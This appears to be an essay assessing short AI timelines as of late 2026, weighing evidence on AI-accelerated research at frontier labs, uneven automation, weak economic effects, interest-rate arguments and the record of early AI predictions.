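Tadepalli had at first endorsed METR's findings and showed that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Greenblatt's model would give an overall speed-up of about 1.6. Tadepalli then worked out how much that sevenfold speed would be worth. Because extra people are worth less than extra speed, the calculation implies that a company needs roughly four times the staff to match the same staff working twice as fast. Sevenfold speed is then worth 49 times the staff, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, to losing its best AI. Tadepalli suspects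 that Anthropic's researchers would reject either trade.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power. If a team makes the same progress with 60% of its people, the AI has made it about 1.3 times as fast (the square root of 1 / 0.6). Speed-ups of that size would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks the real effect is only a little larger.

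The comparison is slightly unfair to METR. GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so the answers measure only what researchers have gained since that model, and they come from a different company. A hypothetical question about losing colleagues may also be no more reliable than a Slack poll. Still, 1.3 is so far below the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported that the larger number deserves little weight.

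The simplest way to tell whether AI's help or extra computing power caused the acceleration is to check whether experimental computing power per researcher rose above its trend, and by how much. The next check is timing. AI's help jumps when a new internal model reaches the staff, whereas computing power jumps when a data centre opens or managers change a budget, so it should be possible to see which the acceleration followed. The best evidence would come from a trial in which a company gave half its teams, chosen at random, an older model for a month and left every team's computing budget alone. The difference in their results would be the newer AI's contribution. A second trial could vary the budgets and keep the AI the same.

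Ordinary company records can't replace such a trial when both causes change together. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but The Rundown AI notes that the supply of computing power had also grown. Anthropic could run the simple checks on its own data, but METR could publish little of what it saw there.

Even a good trial would not fully separate AI's contribution from that of added computing power. If Anthropic moved chips into experiments because AI had made more experiments worth running, some of what the chips achieved is due to AI. Tadepalli expects more experimental computing power precisely because AI is making researchers more productive, so the objection can reduce AI's share of the acceleration but not eliminate it.

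Part of the acceleration may also have been a single jump. Looking only at Anthropic's public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos, a new and more capable line of models, brought a large one-time gain and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz considers this a valid reading of the public data but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a mixture also fits well, with a jump at Mythos and then progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That is still a large acceleration, but on this reading a forecaster who extends METR's figure of 1.9 is partly assuming that the jump will happen again.

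### Automation is uneven

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often coding agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

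Uneven automation limits how much AI can speed up a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 75 of them instantly. The other 25 hours remain, so the project goes at most four times as fast, however good AI becomes at the part it already does. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90 of the 100 hours instantly. The stages that AI does badly therefore matter most, and at OpenAI these include deciding what to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company sorted its agents' work into six phases of research. Between January and August, the agents did more work in several phases but still rarely did high-level planning.

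OpenAI draws a similar conclusion in *Research acceleration* (2026), the September edition of the series. The company wrote that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of AI use, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) quotes the company as saying in November that "humans are still central to AI development", although some of its researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

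However, these numbers are rising fast. A rough way to project them is to extend the ratio of successes to failures. For the two-to-four-hour tasks, that ratio nearly tripled in seven months, from 0.30 in March to 0.85 in October. If it grew by the same factor in each of the next two seven-month periods, the success rate would reach about 87% in December 2027. The same calculation for the longer tasks also gives about 87%. AI like that would be very useful, but a company whose agents still failed one in eight half-day tasks would probably want people to notice the failures. This trend therefore suggests that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive somewhat after 2027.

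Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and the mix of tasks may have changed, since people hand over harder work as agents improve. OpenAI aims to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. That date is later than the AI Futures Project's, and the milestone is less demanding.

Google DeepMind's evidence looks even less dramatic. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people stayed involved.

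Six weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was speaking to the Financial Times about four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs without people.

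Both statements could be true. The October report was about the speed of the whole research process, and AI can help with many steps before the whole process gets noticeably faster. The company may also have sped up during the autumn. But four models in five weeks is poor evidence of faster research, because they were variants of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a chief executive has reasons to describe new products favorably. Where the two statements conflict, the safety report deserves more weight.

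Tadepalli thinks Google DeepMind's recent success counts against the theory that AI labour now decides which company leads. Many observers, including Tadepalli, had written the company off because its rivals had better internal models to help with research. It caught up anyway, with automation figures closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. However, a company that is behind can copy what others have shown to be possible, so catching up may need less help from AI than leading does.

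### Work that a program can't grade

METR's time horizons are often criticised because the tasks are tidier than most real work. When Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks, the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, because so few hard tasks were left. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design isn't good enough to justify the importance people attach to it.

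METR has since dealt with the statistical problem by adding much harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also tested open-ended work, with mixed results. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently an evaluation can be competent and still not be something a researcher would want to use. The change in a year is large, but verbal grades can't be used to predict a date, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

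Naam estimates that, for the models OpenAI's staff had at the time, the horizon implied by benchmarks at 80% success is 33 times the one in OpenAI's own data on real work. For Google the ratio is 41. (The larger ratios of 133 and 177 compare the companies' data with the best model available anywhere.) A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks, real work is about a year and a half behind at the recent pace, or three years behind at the older one.

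That claim depends mostly on whether the condition after "if" holds. Naam's finding of slow growth inside OpenAI from June to October counts against it, but OpenAI's success rates at least doubled between March and October, which would be strange if progress on real work had stalled. Perhaps most of the gain came before June. If the lag keeps growing, benchmarks are of little use for predicting when AI will match experts.

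Patel replies that AI research has plenty of goals that can be checked, even if most jobs don't. These include pretraining loss, how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that someone first has to turn a vague aim into a measure that an AI can't satisfy by cheating, which she considers most of the work of making AGI. METR's evaluation-design task tests a very similar skill, so the models' improvement on it is one of the more important numbers to watch in 2027.

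### Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop

Erdil's median is long even though he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He told Patel that he disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of computing power stays fixed and the supply of real data stays roughly fixed, but better AI uses them more efficiently to make still better AI. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement, so that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin to be confident in it, and gives it a 10–20% chance within three years.

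Whether such a loop explodes depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Suppose the first round is worth one year of ordinary progress, and each round sets off another 70% as large. The total is 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + ..., or about 3.3 years of progress, and then the loop dies out. If each round is instead 110% as large as the one before, the rounds keep growing until some other limit stops them. The percentage falls if algorithms get harder to find or if there aren't enough chips for experiments. The doubling at Anthropic shows that a first round has probably happened, but it is weak evidence about whether the percentage is closer to 70% or 110%.

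Without the loop, progress depends on building data centres and gathering data, which takes years. Erdil's forecast reflects this. He gives about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2040. These are nearly the same event, and if we treat them as one, he would expect only about a 4% chance a year after 2028 if it hadn't happened by then. Kokotajlo is somewhat unsure what would follow the full automation of AI research, but thinks a large acceleration is more likely than not.

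Some of the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo may reflect which company each knows more about. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, which found no significant speed-up in its own research, and Kokotajlo relies heavily on METR's study of Anthropic.

### Does AGI need an idea that nobody has had?

An older argument for long timelines is that language models lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning from experience, and that only a new idea could supply it. On this view, making models bigger produces ever smaller gains, and one can't forecast a breakthrough by extrapolating past trends.

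This argument has become weaker in mathematics. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written partly in response to *AI 2027*, found no sign that language models were on a path like that of AlphaGo, which used reinforcement learning to surpass every human Go player. By late 2026, AI had solved Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which it proved with a mathematician's guidance. These results are much closer to AlphaGo's than most sceptics expected. When one sceptic predicted no superhuman AI engineers before 2030, Kokotajlo asked whether METR's time horizon would also level off within a year instead of growing at least fourfold. It grew about twelvefold between March 2025 and March 2026.

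The sceptics can reply that mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check, and that models still don't learn on the job as people do. Patel agrees that models have that last weakness but disagrees about how long it will last.

A missing idea need not take decades to find. Kokotajlo once guessed that each year might bring an 8% chance of a breakthrough, for example in continual learning, that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two. At that rate, the chance of a breakthrough within five years is about 34% (1 − 0.92^5). If AI made the search three times as fast, the chance would be about 71%. Anyone who uses the missing idea to support a timeline of several decades must therefore think that AI will do little to help find it. That was easy to believe in 2023 but is harder now that AI has produced new mathematical ideas, although choosing a research direction is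 still one of the things AI does least.

### How the growth curve moves the date

The original *AI 2027* forecast came with a mathematical model, and in 2025 a critic published a long technical attack on it. One version of the model started from METR's time horizon and extended it until AI could do the work of a superhuman programmer. Each doubling of the time horizon took the same time in some simulations and 10% less time than the one before in others. The critic objected mainly to the simulations with shrinking doubling times.

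If each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes five months, then infinitely many doublings take only 50 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. The forecast also depends little on how capable AI is today. Starting from a horizon of one hour, AI would reach a working month of 167 hours after 27 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, it would take 43 months. If every doubling took five months, it would take 37 months from one hour and 96 months from one second.

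The forecasters had a reason to expect each doubling to take less time than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may take more. The critic thought this reasoning was weak, and showed that several very different curves fitted the historical data about equally well. Readers also complained that the model had no error bars on some of its most important assumptions. More recent evidence is inconclusive. The near-linear relation that Fithian found for tasks longer than half an hour gives no sign that later doublings get easier, but few of the tasks were long enough to test the idea properly.

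The table applies the same 10% change to METR's November figures, a horizon of 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Target horizon | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 17 months, spring 2028 | 22 months, autumn 2028 | 29 months, spring 2029 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 23 months, autumn 2028 | 34 months, autumn 2029 | 53 months, spring 2031 |

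For the longer target, the first and last columns are two and a half years apart. No one could tell these curves apart today, since the second doubling would differ by only about 11 days either way. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the whole debate when he says that small changes in how fast progress accelerates dramatically change when things happen.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He disagreed with the critic about method and philosophy, but accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the description of the model. The authors have since replaced the model, and the new one's forecasts have also moved a good deal. About three months after its release, the AI Futures Project brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's revised tasks and results from newly tested models.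 A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Because the median moved by more than a year in about three months, it should have wide error bars.

The critique weakened the model more than it weakened the general case for short timelines. One reader noticed that on the critic's own graph, METR's plain exponential trend reached the critical level before 2032, and the faster recent trend reached it before 2028. Neither trend assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last.

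### Which objections would overturn the forecasts?

Uncertainty about the growth curve mostly moves dates by a few years. Patchy automation does the same, as long as the weak parts keep improving. The case for 2027 depends on AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic, so the computing-power explanation could remove most of that case. But METR's time horizons would still be growing quickly on public models. Many people who accept all three objections could reasonably keep a median around 2030.

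Delays can add up, however. Suppose that AI needs a one-year horizon in real work, and that its horizon there is shorter than on benchmarks by Naam's factor of 33. Reaching one year would then take about 11 doublings from METR's figure of 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in spring 2030, but at seven months it would happen in mid-2033, which is too late for a short timeline.

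Three objections would overturn short timelines if they are right. The first is that AI keeps falling further behind on work that no program can grade. The second is that skill at AI research doesn't spread to other fields without data that people must collect slowly. This would overturn the forecasts for top-expert AI but not those for a superhuman AI researcher. The third is that AGI needs a new idea that AI can't help find. Erdil's objection is nearly as serious, because without a feedback loop the remaining progress has to come from chips and data, which he expects to take until about 2040. Present evidence is weakest on these points, so it doesn't support a confident forecast that top-expert AI will arrive by 2028 or that it is decades away.

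## Why has ordinary life changed so little if AI is so capable?

In November 2026, the month AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, US unemployment was 4%. AI has so far changed the economy much less than it has changed mathematics. Some of the reasons are unrelated to how capable AI is, while others suggest that it is less capable than its best results make it seem.

### What has and hasn't changed

Many people use AI at work, but most use it lightly. A Gallup poll, summarised in *AI at Work, Quantified*, found that half of American workers had used it at work at least a few times in a year. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, Epoch AI found that 57% of those who design systems and software used AI for that work, compared with 25% of those who maintain records. AI rarely did most or all of a task. Even when it did, workers reported saving time on only 53% of tasks.

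According to Todd, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. If AI cuts the time for each of those tasks by a third, total working time falls by only 1.9%. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year, which would be hard to notice.

AI companies have grown very fast. Todd reports that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. But US GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so even if every customer were American, that revenue would equal only about 0.3% of GDP.

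Building AI has had a more visible effect on the economy than using it. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). (An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace.) The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which was driven by the AI buildout and software. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% in the first estimate.

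But much of that equipment is imported, and GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on imported chips, the project adds $3 billion to GDP. For this reason, the economist James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), calls AI's net contribution "more modest" than the investment figures suggest. Hamilton gives the average growth rate since 1947 as 3.1%, so 4.3% is above average but not unprecedented. Growth also varies widely between quarters, and Brown's figures put it at 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

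If AI were helping people get much more done, labour productivity (output per hour worked) should rise. It grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), close to its average of 2.2% a year since 1947. In the third quarter alone it grew much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020, but it would take several such quarters to show a lasting change. In manufacturing, productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.5%.

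The job market is weak but not collapsing. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the previous two months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Strong output with little hiring is roughly what one would see if AI were starting to replace workers, but high borrowing costs also discourage hiring, and the monthly jobs figure has a margin of error of more than 100,000. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports that employment changed little in every major industry. If AI had begun replacing office workers on a large scale, employment in some industries should have changed noticeably.

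DeBoer would lose the bet described earlier if unemployment went above 18% or productivity grew by more than 8% in a year. Unemployment and productivity growth are both far below those levels.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions limit how fast a technology spreads. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish three stages: progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the changes people and organisations must make before those products do much good. Methods can advance quickly while the last stage takes decades.

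Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electric power. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around electricity and reorganised the work.

AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, many American hospitals used a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests, but when outside researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed about two thirds of the cases. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test the next tool slowly.

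Alexander disagreed in the AI Futures Project's reply. He argued that AI was already spreading faster than other recent technologies, and that many professionals and people in government had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. One reader answered that using a chatbot is different from letting AI run a process, and pointed out that some offices still want documents signed in pen and faxed, four decades after they began using email.

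Both sides can find support in the surveys. Half of American workers have tried AI at work, which is rapid adoption for a technology that most of them first heard of in late 2022. But few have handed whole tasks over to it, which is the kind of adoption that would change employment.

Software companies adopted AI early, but even there the gains have been slow to spread through the business. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes at those that had not. Both coding assistants and more independent agents made people more productive at coding, but the firms' software output and employment changed less than those gains would suggest.

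With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before the company uses it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. An executive who looked only at how fast people wrote code would think AI had transformed the firm, but customers might notice little.

Another reason for the gap is that people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value AI helped them create, rather than how much faster it made them. A researcher might use AI to build a interactive dashboard in an hour when it would once have taken days. The speed-up is huge, but the dashboard may add little value if the researcher would never have spent days on it.

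Slow adoption is a poor argument for long timelines if a timeline predicts what AI will be able to do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, life would stay fairly normal for years after AI matched top experts, so we can't conclude from normal life today that AI is still far from that level. Their argument is much stronger against predictions that the whole economy will change soon after AI reaches that level.

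Adoption delays also affect AI companies least. They can use a new model on their own research before releasing it, and they need no regulator's approval to let it edit their code. So the feedback loop in the AI Futures Project's forecasts could start while hospitals and banks were still testing older models.

### Failing at easy things

Other explanations for why ordinary life has changed so little concern what AI can do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. They collected embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, sorted them into types, and wrote new questions of the same types. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries, and only if a wrong answer would look absurd. One question is how many of the coffee mugs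 at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and 100% when given several tries. But the questions come in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, these five averaged 85.8%, so they could answer the questions but did not do so every time. Of the remaining mistakes, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

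Small error rates add up over long jobs. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time (0.97^20). An employer would then have to check all the work, which takes up much of the time saved. Models can catch some of their own errors, and these questions were chosen because AI had trouble with them, so 97% understates AI's accuracy on most office tasks. Still, the results help explain how AI can prove a famous conjecture and remain hard to trust with an expense report. Failed attempts at a proof don't matter if a computer can check the one that succeeds, but an expense report has to be right the first time.

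Such mistakes also seem to be getting rarer. The questions were chosen based on models from spring 2026, and the best models tested by November got nearly all of them right on one try.

### Weaker models and narrow gains

Most people who use chatbots don't pay for them, and free plans usually limit access to the best models. Other models can be much worse. Consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that Kelly and colleagues chose to represent both the leading models and the fast, cheaper ones. Someone whose idea of AI comes from a model near the bottom of that range has seen real failures, but those failures are weak evidence about the best models, and even weaker evidence about the unreleased ones that AI companies use for research.

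The largest gains have also come in fields where few people work. The AI100 study, which publishes an expert report every five years, identifies the creative industries, mathematics and software development as three fields that AI is already transforming (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Software developers are about 1% of American workers. Research mathematicians are a tiny fraction of that, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not change how a restaurant or a school operates.

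Whether this counts against short timelines depends on whether AI's methods will also work where answers are hard to check. The economy has changed little so far, which is consistent with both possibilities.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Personal impressions can also make AI seem more useful than it is. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment with 16 software developers, all experienced contributors to the open-source projects they worked on. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Fortune reported that they expected AI to speed them up. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

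The result surprised many people who followed AI closely. Kokotajlo said it had lengthened his timelines somewhat. But the result was for the tools of early 2025, and METR has since tried twice to measure how things have changed.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes the first attempt, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. AI now seemed to make them faster, but the margins of error included no effect. The experiment had also become hard to run because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed the developers and tasks that would have shown the largest gains, so the true speed-up was probably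 higher than the estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that avoided this problem by having everyone use AI and randomly assigning each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

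| Experiment | Comparison | Effect on time taken | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025, 16 developers | AI against no AI | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | AI against no AI | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | AI against no AI | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |
| Published November 2026 | Newer model against older model | About 45% shorter | Not comparable |

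The pilot resembles a very small version of the trial that would show how much AI is speeding up research at a company like Anthropic. But making a script faster is a clear, measurable goal, which suits AI well, and METR published the result as an unpolished note. Assuming the same gain for research in general would be risky.

The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, including the 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. But its finding that AI slowed programmers down by 19% is more than a year and a half old, and the tools have changed greatly since, so it is no longer good evidence that AI slows programmers down today.

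### Do financial markets expect a transformation?

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their expectations might be a better guide than how life feels. In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that short timelines should mean high real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation), whether people expect AI to bring enormous growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have even less, so borrowers must offer more to attract savings.

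Economists often write the relationship roughly as:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is 0, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If people expected consumption to grow 20% a year instead, the rate would be 21%.

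Most investors are unsure, so suppose they see a 50% chance that within 30 years they will be dead, or so rich that another $100 hardly matters. A bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years is then worth about half as much to them as it would otherwise be. At half the price, the bond earns an extra 2.3% a year, because money growing at that rate roughly doubles in 30 years. If the bond paid out in 10 years instead, the same chance of death or riches by then would add 7.2% a year.

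| Chance that the money will hardly matter by the end | Extra yearly return on a 10-year bond | Extra yearly return on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| 25% | 2.9 percentage points | 1.0 percentage points |
| 50% | 7.2 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. The academic version of their argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds evidence from many countries that long-term real rates rise when people expect faster growth.

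One reply, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can mean more of the same goods, or better goods and new ones. If money will buy a cure for ageing in 2040, a dollar may be worth more to its owner then than now, so people would want to save, and interest rates could fall.

Critics have also doubted that the risk of extinction would make people spend more. Savings are useful only if people survive, so a person might reasonably plan for survival. Even among people who say extinction is likely, few act as though they were certain of it.

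Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds a different reason for rates to rise. If AI replaces workers, income will go to whoever controls the AI, and that may depend on how wealthy people are when it arrives, so households would compete to build wealth beforehand. In Maresca's model, this competition raises interest rates well before any breakthrough, while people accept lower returns on productive capital in order to own it. Low interest rates would then be stronger evidence against short timelines, provided that ordinary savers think this far ahead.

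Real interest rates have risen since the original argument was made. The yield on 30-year US inflation-protected bonds was about 1.5% in early 2023 and about 2.5% for much of 2025. In the table above, an extra percentage point corresponds to a 25% chance of transformation within 30 years. But the rise doesn't require investors to believe in AGI. Governments have been borrowing heavily, central banks raised rates to fight inflation, and AI companies are competing for money to build data centres, which also pushes rates up. In November 2026, Brown described higher borrowing costs and inflation of 3.8%, and thought strong growth might give the Federal Reserve more room to raise rates.

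If investors thought AI was as likely as not to transform the economy within ten years, 10-year real interest rates would probably be about seven percentage points higher than usual. Rates have not risen by anything like that much, so investors as a group do not share the shortest timelines, or at least do not expect AI to transform the economy soon.

The strength of this evidence depends on how well markets can price such an event. Traders normally correct a mistake because they profit from doing so. But a trader who correctly predicts extinction would not survive to profit, and one who correctly predicts a boom would profit when extra money matters least. Most investors also see the same normal world as everyone else, and have not read METR's redacted evidence. Interest rates are therefore a modest reason to doubt an imminent economic transformation, but they provide almost no evidence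 about whether a company will have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### What forecasters expected by now

Most people with short timelines who wrote down their expectations did not predict economic upheaval by late 2026, so its absence does not count heavily against short timelines.

In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He also expected most of the economy to carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". He says most forecasters agreed that large effects on GDP and employment would not have appeared by now.

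*AI 2027* appeared a month later and describes a late 2026 in which AI has started to take jobs but has also created new ones. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. The stock market rises 30% over the year, which would be unusually good but has happened before. There is no mass unemployment, and most people outside technology could recognise this as an ordinary year. The description was published before anyone could have seen that the economy stayed calm.

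Other people with short timelines did predict visible effects. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until May 2030, so the warning has not failed. But unemployment of 4% a year and a half later makes the early part of the range look wrong, and should slightly lower confidence in the rest. Christiano's gradual picture, combined with a very early date for top-expert AI, has matched events even less well.

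The next year or two will be a better test of the AI Futures Project's forecast. In *AI 2027*, the leading company releases a cheap AI remote worker in July 2027, and employers almost stop hiring new programmers. Todd notes that events have so far moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario put that release 27 months after its publication, so at the slower pace it would come between about October 2027 and mid-2028. If employers are still hiring junior programmers as usual at the end of 2028, it will be much harder to defend the forecast by saying that it predicted no change in hiring by then.

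## What do base rates say about predictions of imminent AI?

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If 12 of a builder's last 20 jobs finished late, a customer should give the next one about a 60% chance of finishing late, whatever the builder promises. Deciding which cases are comparable is the hard part. The customer could count every builder in town, or only this builder's kitchen jobs, and get a very different number. Forecasters call the chosen set of cases a reference class, and there is no rule for choosing the right one.

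AGI fits several reference classes. People have predicted it before and been wrong, researchers have tried to build it for 70 years, and it resembles other ambitious technologies. Some people also think predictions of it resemble predictions of the end of the world. All these classes suggest a low starting probability for AGI within five years, but how low depends heavily on which class is used.

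### What the early forecasters wrote

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the best-known early predictions in a 1957 speech, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They based these predictions on a few early programs and the speed of research in the field.

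A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. AI has proved important theorems by now, but the deadline for that prediction was also 1967. When a philosopher asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction, Simon replied that he considered the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

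None of the four was a prediction of AGI. Muehlhauser (2016) read many early forecasts in context and concluded that people often exaggerate how extreme the famous ones were. In 1960 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that he meant AGI, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage even when machines can do everything, since it depends only on how well each does one task relative to others. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do seems to have been nearly as bold as it sounds, and it was wrong.

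I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, was more explicit. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine-led science would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

The most embarrassing quotation may be false. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and Muehlhauser found the article full of errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

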